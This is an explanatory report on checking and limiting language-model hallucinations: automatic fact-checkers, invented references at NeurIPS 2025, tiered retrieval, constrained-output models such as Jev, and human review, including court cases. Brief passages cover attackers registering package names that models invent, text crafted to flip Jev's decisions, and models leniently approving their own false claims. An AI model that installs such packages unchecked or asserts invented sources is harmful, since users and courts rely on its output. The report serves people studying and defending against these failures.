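| FActScore (2023) | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
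| SAFE (2024) | Google results, five searches per claim | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE (2025) | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore's main weakness here was that it checked claims against only one page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which the film's page supports but Flaherty's doesn't. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with its title, and then searches the web. BAFE is Zhao and colleagues' own checker, so an independent test on other kinds of text would be useful.

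A checker's agreement with people also depends on the share of claims that are true. If 95% of the claims in a text are true, a checker that accepts every claim agrees with people 95% of the time without catching any of the false ones.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared its checker with two older ones on 157 ChatGPT biographies. The automatic scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the checker and the language model it used. TriQua's score for a biography was off by about 8 percentage points on average. These figures are for whole biographies, so they don't show whether TriQua judges single claims better than BAFE does.

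### What splitting can lose

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of splitting a sentence into claims with the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a checker reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it may find a source that includes the overseas departments and reject a correct statement. If it keeps the sentence whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim false. TriQua stores the population as the core claim, with the date and the exclusion attached. It searches for all three parts together but marks each one separately, so a wrong year would leave the other two correct.

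*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only the sentences that seem to need it. It draws a graph of each sentence, with a point for each person, place or thing and a line wherever the sentence links two of them. If the points are all connected and no two are more than three lines apart, it checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks each link. If the evidence doesn't settle a link, it rewrites the link as a fuller claim and searches again. The researchers report that *ElementCheck* had the best average results of the checkers they compared.

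Splitting an answer into claims seems rarely to distort it outright. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers manually examined 410 claims split from answers. Only one misstated the original answer, and 13 made no sense without their context. However, a claim that has lost its date may still make sense on its own.

### Invented references at NeurIPS 2025

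A citation needs two separate checks. A database lookup can usually show whether the source exists, but a person or a program has to read the source to judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, each after review by at least three researchers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI text detection tools, reported that it had scanned 4,841 of them. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented references from 53 papers, or about 1.1% of those scanned. Some should have been easy to spot, such as one that names its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others".

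Other references combine details of real papers. One credits a paper on recommending products to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. Its title comes from one real paper, and its authors, year and conference come from another. A program that looked up the title and the authors separately would find both, so it has to find a single record in which the title, authors, year and conference or journal all match.

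Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their main fault. He classed 66 as wholly invented and 27 as a mixture of real and false details. In four, the main fault was a genuine identifier, such as a link or preprint number, that led to a different paper, and 29 more had this as a secondary fault. In about a third of the references, then, a reader who followed the identifier would have reached a real paper other than the one cited. Ansari sorted the references alone, and another reader might draw the categories differently.

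A lookup must also find the work itself, not just a mention of it. Ansari found one of the invented references in another bibliography and suggests that a model learned it there. That bibliography appears to come from an earlier version of the same NeurIPS paper, so this explanation is doubtful. Invented references do get copied, though, and a web search for the title may then find only other citations of it.

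In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) quotes the conference board's reply that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. The board suggested that some authors may have asked a language model to format a reference from a partial description. That explanation fits at least one case, in which researchers told GPTZero that they had meant to cite a different, real paper with the same first author. The board's reply is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't help a reader trying to find the source.

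Invented references appear to be growing more common. Nature (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences. The share with at least one possibly invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts about 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences, and the two sets may overlap. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, reports three confirmed invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main American conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

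### Whether a source supports the sentence

All these counts measure only whether the cited works exist. A paper that cites a real study for something the study never found would pass GPTZero's check, so 1.1% is not an estimate of how many NeurIPS papers contain a misleading citation. *HalluHard* suggests that models often make this kind of error in their own answers, even with web search.

To check whether a source supports a claim, a program finds the relevant passage and has a language model judge whether the claim follows from it. The program needs the full text, since an abstract often omits the detail needed. It also has to detect differences in scope. For example, a trial in adults doesn't support a claim about children, even if nearly every word matches.

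The presence of a citation is poor evidence that a sentence is supported. In 2023, Min and colleagues examined PerplexityAI, an assistant with web search, and found citations in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even an accurate checker can be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It flags 18 false claims and 49 of the 980 true ones, so only 18 of the 67 flagged claims (27%) are false.

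In general, the share of flags that are right is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of claims that are false, s is the share of false claims the checker catches, and f is the share of true claims it wrongly flags. The table shows how the result changes.

| False claims per 1,000 | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 67 | 27% |
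| 20 | 99% | 5% | 69 | 29% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 200 | 90% | 5% | 220 | 82% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, while catching more of the false claims hardly helps, because nearly all the wrong flags come from the much larger number of true claims. The last row also shows that a checker's flags become less reliable as the model it checks improves, even if the checker doesn't change.

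The checker in the first row is still useful. Only two of the 933 claims it doesn't flag are false, an error rate of about 0.2%, compared with 2% for all the claims. But a system that deleted every flagged claim would remove 49 true claims along with 18 false ones, so it makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to check the claim again.

Vendors tend to advertise the share of errors caught. GPTZero claims that its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, and Goldman reports that the company also claims more than 99% accuracy. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's false alarm rate is higher than its rate of missed errors, because it flags anything it can't find online, including genuine archive documents. They don't give the false alarm rate.

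That missing figure matters because invented references are rare. If 200 of 200,000 references were invented, a checker that was right about 99% of both real and invented references would flag 198 invented ones and 1,998 real ones, so only 9% of its flags would be right. GPTZero's list is more trustworthy than that because an employee reviewed every flag. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a similar review of 464 suspicious references confirmed 30 as invented. The reviewers were deliberately conservative, so some of the other 434 may also be invented.

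### Running code, recomputing figures and applying rules

Some claims can be checked without relying on a language model to interpret text. If a model writes a program, software can run it on inputs with known correct outputs. A test of a program that counts the days between two dates might include a leap year. If the program calls an invented function, it stops with an error when it reaches that line. However, passing the tests shows only that the program works in the cases tried. If the same model writes the program and the tests, the same error about the task may appear in both.

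Figures are often easy to recompute. If an answer states that sales rose from £3.2 million to £4 million, "an increase of 20%", a few lines of code will show that the increase is 25%. Software can also compare a stated figure with an official one. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that states the Bank of Canada's interest rate as 4.25%. The system retrieves the bank's current figure and flags the answer if the two differ, however confident the model is.

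Recomputing a figure doesn't show that the inputs were the right ones. Gemini's figure for small boat arrivals, described above, came from correctly subtracting numbers that covered the wrong period, so checking only the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

Formal rules work for questions such as loan eligibility. A developer writes the lender's policy as conditions that a program can evaluate, and the program compares the model's answer with the result. The program should also check the model's stated reason. In another of Pesaranghader and Li's examples, a model correctly recommends rejecting a mortgage but gives the limit on a ratio as 0.7 when the guidelines set it at 0.6. For an applicant with a ratio of 0.65, the same mistake would lead to the wrong decision.

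The strictest version of this check is in mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. But it can't detect when the formal statement differs from what the user meant, just as an automated checker can't detect when someone has translated a lender's policy wrongly into code. Someone still has to compare the formal version with the original question or policy. Most claims in ordinary prose have no formal version, so developers often ask a language model to judge them.

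### When a model checks itself

Using the model that wrote an answer to judge it is the cheapest option, but if the model has learned a wrong date, it will judge the answer against that same date. A related model trained on much the same text is likely to share many of its gaps and errors.

Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims generated by three systems, including ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT judged them either with retrieved Wikipedia passages or without them.

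| Claims judged true (%) | People, using Wikipedia | ChatGPT, from memory | ChatGPT, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's claims | 42.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| ChatGPT's claims | 58.3 | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| PerplexityAI's claims | 71.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |

When ChatGPT checked claims from memory, it approved 90% of its own, although people found support for only 58%. It was just as lenient with InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. It approved a smaller share of PerplexityAI's claims, even though more of those were true. This pattern could arise because ChatGPT shares mistakes with the models it checked leniently, or because it rejects obscure true facts it has never learned. With retrieved passages, its verdicts moved much closer to the human ones for all three systems.

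These models date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones probably detect more of their own errors. But the weakness arose because a model has no independent record to check its memory against, and that is still true.

Chain-of-Verification is a method meant to make self-checking less circular. The model drafts an answer, writes questions about the facts in it, answers each question separately and then revises the draft. Asking "When did Ada Lovelace die?" without showing the draft prevents the model from copying the date it gave there. Like answering twice, this can expose an error that varies between attempts, but not one that the model makes every time.

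*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) compared self-verification with retrieval on engineering questions. Self-verification alone reached a FActScore of 55.9 and retrieval alone reached 60.8. A system that retrieved documents and then used them to verify its answer reached 71.4. Joseph reports a 28% improvement over self-verification alone. The gain over retrieval alone is 17%.

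The comparison has no baseline that uses neither method, so it doesn't show whether self-verification alone helped. The models were also old, and the description is careless in places. For example, it lists a 65-billion-parameter Llama 2, but Meta never released Llama 2 in that size. The result is plausible but needs repeating. It fits with the ChatGPT experiment, in which the same model became a much better judge once it had evidence to read.

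### Spending more checks on doubtful claims

Searching for evidence on every claim is slow and expensive, so some systems run a cheap check first and a more expensive one only on claims still in doubt. BAFE, for example, searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. It took a quarter of SAFE's time and a seventh of its cost, and its verdicts matched people's more often. Part of the saving comes from running one search per claim instead of five. BAFE still takes seven minutes, which is too long for a live chat. Running the checks in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost.

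A system can also use a claim's position in the text to decide how much effort to spend checking it. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies, 97% of the claims in the first sentence were supported, compared with about 91% of those in the rest of the biography. Their experiments suggest that the model produced its most reliable information first and then moved on to less reliable details. They found little sign that early mistakes caused later ones.

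*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system whose tiers cover the whole process of answering. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answers without searching, splits its answer into claims and scores its confidence in them. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it searches trusted sources for the subject, such as medical or legal databases, writes a new answer from what it finds and checks each claim against the documents. If that fails, it tries the open web, and if that also fails, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

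The researchers tested the system on five sets of questions. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared each answer with the one the same Llama model gave without search. The last column shows the share of claims in the system's answers that the retrieved documents did not support.

| Question set | Questions judged | Tiered system preferred | Tie | Plain model preferred | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
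| TimeQA (who held a post when) | 86 | 72 | 10 | 4 | 13.6% |
| MMLU Global Facts (statistics) | 50 | 39 | 8 | 3 | 33.1% |
| FreshQA (current events) | 150 | 97 | 37 | 16 | 15.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common myths) | 150 | 82 | 56 | 12 | 15.1% |
| HaluEval (general questions) | 150 | 75 | 45 | 30 | 21.2% |

TimeQA had 150 questions, but the researchers lost 64 when they used up their search quota. The last figure for FreshQA covers only the 34 questions that called for a factual answer. Haque and colleagues attribute the 33% for statistics mostly to small differences in units and dates, which affect the percentage more when an answer has only two or three claims.

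The system clearly beat the plain model, but any system with a search engine might do the same. To show what the tiers add, the researchers would have needed to compare the system with one that searches for every question. They also don't report how much money or time the system takes. The closest figure they give is the share of HaluEval questions for which it skipped the search, 20%, which is a modest saving.

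The early exit is also the riskiest part of the design, because it relies on the model's judgment of its own claims. A false claim can skip the evidence check if the model is confident in it. For questions where mistakes could do serious harm, it would be safer to decide by subject which claims to check, so that the system searches for evidence on every drug dose, for example, however confident the model is.

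Tiers work better after a check that uses evidence. Suppose a slower checker examines only the 67 claims flagged in the earlier example, instead of all 1,000. If it also catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first checker, it keeps the flags on about 16 false claims and two or three true ones. Of the remaining flags, 87% are correct, but about four false claims get through instead of two.

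None of these checks deals with a false assumption in the question. When Haque and colleagues' system was asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, it retrieved pages about his 2022 victory, then his only one, and confirmed that he had won a second. About 14 of the 65 cases where the system did worse than the plain model involved errors of this kind. The researchers propose checking, before the search begins, whether a question is answerable.

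## Limiting what the model can say and do

A developer can design a system so that certain errors cannot happen, or cannot do much damage, however wrong the model is. A chatbot that can only route a customer's message to one of three departments cannot invent a refund policy, and one without permission to send money cannot pay the wrong person. These limits apply to every output, so unlike uncertainty scores and evidence checks, they do not depend on detecting which outputs are false.

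### Fixed labels, forms and copied quotations

Suppose a shop's software asks a language model whether a message belongs to billing, shipping or repairs. Without restrictions, the model might name a department that doesn't exist. To prevent this, the software can ignore everything except the probabilities of the three permitted answers, and rescale those so that they add up to 1:

P(k) = p(k) / Σ p(j)

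Here p(k) is the model's original probability for answer k, and the sum runs over the permitted answers. If the original probabilities are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, they add up to 0.45. The rescaled values are then 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, so the software chooses billing.

Rescaling can hide a sign that none of the listed options fits. In this example the model put 55% of its probability on something outside the list, perhaps because the message was a job application, yet billing ends up with 67%. The list should therefore include "none of these", and the software can pass the message to a person if the listed options had a low total before rescaling.

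For longer outputs, developers can use a form with permitted values for each field. The software then blocks any token that would break the format. A form can rule out 31 February or a currency that the company doesn't use, but it will accept 8 March when the invoice is dated 3 March. A badly designed form can also cause hallucination. If the date is compulsory and the invoice has none, the model has to make one up, so each field needs a "not stated" option.

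A form can also make errors easier to trace. Meta (2026) describes a classifier in its privacy systems that takes a fixed request and returns a fixed set of fields, including the rule that matched, a trace of the decision and the versions used. The classification can still be wrong, but staff can use this record to replay and investigate it.

Quotations need a different restriction. To quote a staff handbook, the model returns the document's label and the sentence's number, and ordinary software copies the words. The model then cannot alter or invent a quotation, but it can still pick the wrong sentence or leave out the next one, which might say that the rule doesn't apply during probation. The same method works for figures. The model writes "Your balance is" followed by a placeholder, and the software fills in the amount from the account. In both cases the user gets less help, because a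 copied sentence doesn't explain how the rule applies to their situation.

### Jev and the claim of no hallucination

TypeSafe AI, a company in San Francisco, applies this kind of restriction in Jev, a model it released in early access on 15 September 2026. Jev reads text but doesn't write any. A developer sends it material, such as a customer's message, with questions of three main types. Jev can choose from a list of up to 255 options, rate the material on a scale, or give the probability that a statement is true.

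TypeSafe's chief executive, Diogo Almeida, claims that Jev "can't hallucinate", according to Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can't hallucinate*, which objects that this is only because Jev chooses among preset options. Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, calls it "close to a definitional guarantee". Both are right about where the guarantee comes from, but it is still useful, because a program that uses Jev never has to deal with an invented court case or a made-up product code.

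However, Jev can still choose the wrong option. If it labels a void contract clause as valid, a lawyer who sees the label reads a false statement, even though Jev didn't compose a sentence. So Jev is free of hallucination only if the word means invention. In its ordinary sense, the word also covers a wrong label that someone reads as fact.

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by testing Jev on 37 public datasets without giving it any examples. The table shows four of the harder datasets. The last column covers only the half of the answers in which Jev reported the most confidence.

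| Dataset | Task | Options | Right, all answers | Right, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | Sort bank customers' messages by purpose | 77 | 79.7% | 96.3% |
| SIB-200 | Sort sentences in 205 language varieties by topic | 7 | 81.5% | 98.2% |
| ANLI | Judge whether a statement follows from a text | 3 | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Emotion | Name the emotion in a short message | 6 | 58.5% | 73.3% |

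Of 1,000 messages to a bank, Jev would label about 203 wrongly. If the bank acted only on the half of the labels Jev was most confident about, it would act on about 19 wrong labels and have to find another way to sort the other 500 messages. Some of Jev's measured errors may come from problems in the datasets, since the categories in Banking77 overlap and the emotion labels came from hashtags. Jev did much better on easier tasks, scoring 96.5% at judging whether a film review was positive. But the researchers suspect that its training data included some well-known English test questions, so its best scores may overstate its ability.

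A fixed list causes particular trouble when the right answer isn't on it. The CLINC150 dataset has 150 kinds of request and an extra option for anything else. Jev picked the extra option for 77.6% of the requests that belonged there and gave the rest one of the 150 ordinary labels. Without the extra option, it would have mislabelled all of these requests.

The wording of the options matters too. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers on Jev and similar models that appeared within days of Jev's release. In one experiment, researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions, so that "no" stood for what "yes" would normally mean. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above chance, though every answer was still in the correct format. In another experiment, adding text designed to mislead Jev without changing the right answer changed 61.4% of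 its correct decisions, while neutral text changed only 2.2%.

Wrong labels can also be harder to notice than invented facts. Jack & Jill, a recruitment company, uses Jev to cut 6,000 candidates for a job to 2,000 before a second model assesses them. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe reported that in a test on 150 past roles, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet. The shortlists therefore dropped about one in twenty of these candidates, and a manager reading a shortlist could not tell that they were missing. The model that Jev replaced did about equally well, so this is a weakness of automatic shortlists in general.

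### What a restricted answer leaves out

A model that returns only a label gives no reasons. This hardly matters for sorting support tickets, but Neely considers it a serious loss in regulated decisions, where the law may require an explanation. He concedes that a model's written reasoning is not a faithful record of its computation, but argues that it is the closest thing outsiders have to an audit trail.

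Writing out intermediate steps can also improve the answer. Tang and Zheng cite earlier research in which models did worse at tasks that need several steps when they were allowed to give only a final answer. Jev got 59.6% on the high-school mathematics questions of a Chinese exam benchmark. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that TypeSafe warns in its own documents against using Jev to count, compare dates or do arithmetic. On TypeSafe's tests of business workflows, Jev agreed with the reference answers 67.8% of the time, the same as Claude Sonnet 5, at about a three-hundredth of the cost. Those reference answers came from two other models rather than people, so the figure measures agreement between models.

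A developer who needs both reasoning and a fixed answer can let an ordinary language model work through the problem first and restrict only its final choice. This costs more and takes longer, but it requires no special product. Deußer and colleagues applied the rescaling described above to an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored higher than Jev on nine datasets and lower on 27. Tang and Zheng have so far found no evidence that Jev's type of output makes a model more accurate than reading the same probabilities from an ordinary one. Jev's clearest advantages are speed and price. The 346,009 requests in the Bonn tests cost $9.15.

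Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* notes that TypeSafe AI recommends a language model for open-ended work. For example, Jev might decide whether a server has a serious fault, and a language model would then read the logs and write the report. That report can contain hallucinations, so the restriction on Jev protects only the decision about the fault.

### Sending some questions elsewhere

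Most chatbots have to write sentences, but not on every subject. Liip, a Swiss digital agency, recommends listing critical topics such as tax, health and law, and giving each one a fixed fallback. For example, a chatbot asked about someone's tax bill could reply that it cannot calculate this and link to the official calculator. Depending on the topic, the fallback could also be expert-approved text or a handover to a member of staff. Liip also advises that the chatbot should not answer when the search results are weak, and should tell users when a question is outside its scope.

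Suppose someone asks a tax office's chatbot, "How much tax will I pay on £45,000, and when is it due?" The software splits this into two questions and assigns each a topic from a fixed list. Calculating tax is a critical topic, so the language model writes nothing about the amount, and the user gets the approved reply with a link to the calculator.

Payment dates are not on the critical list, so the second question triggers a search of the office's own pages. The best passage scores 0.82, above the developer's minimum relevance score of 0.70, so the model answers from it with a link. If the best score had been 0.55, the user would have received a fixed message with a phone number, saying that the chatbot could not find the date. A high score shows only that a passage is about the right subject, so last year's payment dates could also pass.

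The office could also connect the calculator to the chatbot. The model would then copy the income into a form, and the calculator would do the arithmetic. The model could still enter the wrong income, so the reply should show the figure the calculator used.

Routing fails when the software assigns a question to the wrong topic. Suppose a health service's chatbot gets 200 questions about drug doses, and its model would answer 5% of them wrongly. Without routing, it would give ten wrong doses. If the router catches 95% of the dose questions, ten still reach the model, and the expected number of wrong doses falls to 0.5. In practice it may be higher, because the questions the router misses are likely to be oddly worded, and the model is also more likely to get those wrong.

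The router will also divert questions that the model could have answered safely. If it mistakes 3% of the other 9,800 questions for dose questions, it will needlessly tell 294 people to ask a pharmacist. The model would also have correctly answered about 180 of the 190 dose questions that the router rightly diverts. Losing these answers is probably worth it to prevent wrong drug doses, but clearly not to prevent wrong opening hours.

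Liip describes hallucination as mainly a problem of data quality and system design, and therefore manageable. That is nearly true for a tax office, whose assistant can cover a fixed list of topics and decline everything else. But a general assistant is expected to discuss almost anything, and nobody can write a fallback response for every subject where a false answer might do harm.

### Invented software packages

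Hallucinations can become a security problem when a model writes code. Programmers usually rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from public registries such as Python's PyPI. Models also suggest packages, some of which don't exist.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and compared the package names they suggested with saved copies of the registries. For Python, 24.7% of the names were invented. The researchers didn't count modules that come with Python as invented, even though they don't appear in the registry. Counting them would have raised the rate to 32.3%, so studies that don't make this correction may report rates that are too high.

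Some of the eight models were very small. One with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it suggested. The average is therefore a poor guide to the large coding assistants of 2026, which probably invent far fewer. But *HalluHard* still found invented installation steps, imports or function calls in replies from two larger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

An invented package name usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer looks for the right package. But the installation succeeds if someone has published harmful code under that name. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that attackers can collect the names that popular models often invent and register them in advance. An assistant that installs packages without asking would then run the attacker's code.

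Giving the models retrieved documents lowered the rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, which is a large improvement but still far too high for a security measure. Always choosing the most probable token lowered it to 19.3%, while DoLa, a method meant to make models more factual, raised it to 32.3%. Outright limits are more reliable:

- A registry check blocks any name that doesn't exist. It fails as soon as an attacker has registered the name.
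- An approved list allows only packages that someone in the organisation has reviewed. An invented name won't be on it, whether or not an attacker has registered it, but programmers have to wait for a review whenever they need something new.
- A pinned version is a record of the exact release to install, often with a digital fingerprint of the file. It keeps out a harmful update to a package that was safe when someone reviewed it, at the cost of delaying useful updates. It doesn't help if the package was harmful from the start.

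*Importing Phantoms* (2025) suggests a way to improve the registry check. It counts a package as hallucinated if it is missing from the registry or first appeared there after the model's knowledge cutoff, because the model could not have learned about a later package in training. A tool could hold these later packages for review. This would delay some legitimate new packages, especially when the assistant had found the name in current documentation, but it would catch a name that an attacker registered last week.

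None of these limits tells a programmer whether the package suits the task, or whether the rest of the code is right.

### Limits on actions

An assistant that can send emails, change files or spend money can act on a hallucination and cause a loss before anyone reads its output. The developer can limit the damage by restricting the assistant's permissions. The surrounding software must enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt such as "never refund more than £50".

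Read-only access suits many tasks. An assistant that answers questions about a company's sales needs to read the database but not change it, so the developer gives it an account that cannot write or delete. A person then has to make any changes the assistant recommends. The assistant can still report the wrong total, and a manager may act on it. It can also reveal private records to someone who shouldn't see them, so the account should cover only the records the task requires.

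For tasks that involve money, the model can interpret the language while ordinary code applies the financial rules. AI Engineer describes an example from TypeSafe in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and the code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit. Even if Jev misreads the message, the code will not refund an ineligible customer.

A limit on each payment needs to be combined with a cap on the daily total. If the maximum refund is £50 and a faulty system approves 400 refunds in a day, the company can lose £20,000. A daily cap of £1,000 limits the loss to that amount, even if every decision is wrong. The cap gives a stronger guarantee than an error rate measured on past cases, because it still holds for new kinds of question and after a change of model. But on a day when many customers have valid claims, it will delay some of their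 refunds.

Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. The system can prepare such an action and wait for a person to confirm it. The confirmation screen should show the recipient and attachment from the command the software is about to run, because a summary written by the model could repeat the mistake the person is supposed to catch. Confirmation takes time, and it works only if the person reads the screen.

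Undo is less of a burden because it lets the assistant work without interruption. The system can keep deleted files in a recovery folder for 30 days and delay outgoing emails by ten minutes. Undo helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and a wrong entry in a rarely used spreadsheet may go unnoticed for a year. The developer also has to log every action so that people can find the changes they need to reverse.

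All of these limits reduce harm, but they don't make the assistant better at its job. Deußer and colleagues also had Jev play text-based games in which it could choose only from the legal actions at each step. In ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, it completed 35% of the tasks within 50 steps and often repeated actions that had achieved nothing. Qwen3.8-27B completed 54.5% under the same restriction. The restriction kept both models from attempting illegal actions, and the step limit ended fruitless attempts, but Jev still left most tasks unfinished.

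## Human review and responsibility for errors

Before most text drafted by a language model reaches a patient, a client or a court, someone has to read it and take responsibility for it. Catching the mistakes therefore depends on that person.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer has to be able to compare the text with its source. TechTarget quotes a clinician who used an AI scribe, a program that turns a medical consultation into a draft note. The patient had said that she could perhaps try to eat more meat for protein, but the note wrongly described her as a vegetarian. The clinician knew what the patient had said and could correct the note, but a colleague who read the uncorrected version a month later would have had no reason to question it.

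A source is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read it. A lawyer with ten minutes to check a brief with 20 citations has 30 seconds for each. That may be enough to check whether a case exists, but not to find out what the court decided. The reviewer also has to understand the source. Judgments often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and someone without legal training could easily mistake that argument for the court's own view.

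Finally, a reviewer needs some reason to doubt the text. In a person's work, clumsy wording or a misspelt name often suggests that the author was careless elsewhere too. A language model's false statements are usually as well written as its true ones, so reviewers rarely get this clue. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty drafts will also probably read the next one less carefully.

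### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers can measure it by giving professionals output that contains known errors.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors work through 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by a language model. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in about two thirds of those four drafts, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The study had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it doesn't show how many mistakes doctors would have made unaided.

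Training in the use of AI might be expected to help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed at least 20 hours of such training, including practice in judging a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

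The doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had faulty recommendations. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss on the faulty cases was about twice as large. All the doctors had access to ChatGPT, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice rather than the overall effect of having a chatbot.

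In a third experiment, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with advice from an image-analysis program. The advice improved their performance overall, but the researchers reported that wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The program was not a language model, and the task was very different from reading a drafted letter, so the 7% is not directly comparable with the two thirds of errors that the primary care doctors missed. Still, asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's is an easy precaution that gives them something to compare the advice with.

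These studies are small, and the participants may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk. On the other hand, errors were much more common in the two studies with language models than they should be in a working product. A reviewer who encounters one error in a hundred drafts has less reason to stay alert than a doctor who encounters four in eighteen.

Beginners may have particular difficulty because they are still learning what a good note looks like. Talwalkar, of the Yale School of Medicine, and others studied how an AI scribe affected the notes of all 104 first-year students at one American medical school. The students first wrote notes without AI after a practical examination in May 2025, and the scribe then produced its own notes of the encounters. The study compared the students' writing before and after but had no randomly assigned group working without the scribe,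 so ordinary practice could explain part of any improvement.

### How invented citations reach a judge

Court filings are the best-documented example of failed review, because judges explain in public what went wrong. A lawyer asks a chatbot for cases that support an argument, and it invents some, with names, courts and page numbers in the right format. A colleague who reads the draft may concentrate on the argument and assume the author has read the cases, and the lawyer who signs it may assume the colleague checked them. If so, the first people to look up an invented case are the opposing lawyers or the judge.

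The French lawyer Damien Charlotin describes *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case from 2023, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. Two lawyers in a suit against an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He penalized them for refusing to correct the record as well as for failing to check the cases originally.

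A Louisiana order of 18 May 2026 shows that finding errors in a draft is not enough if nobody checks the corrected version. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a lawyer used Claude to write a motion to exclude evidence from a personal injury case. A law clerk read the first draft and found invented quotations. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it.

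Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations in the filed version that did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The lawyer told the court he had believed the output was accurate. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," the judge wrote. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. He also granted part of the motion, so the client's legal position evidently had some merit without the quotations.

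In both cases the lawyers relied on the chatbot again after someone had questioned its work. The clerk's discovery should have led someone to open every decision cited and read the relevant passage, because one invented quotation is good evidence that there are more.

Other penalties have been heavier. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after three filings with fictitious or inaccurate citations. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that filings must include verification that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Such a rule makes it harder for a lawyer to claim that someone else was responsible for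 checking, but it doesn't provide more time for checking.

### What the case counts show

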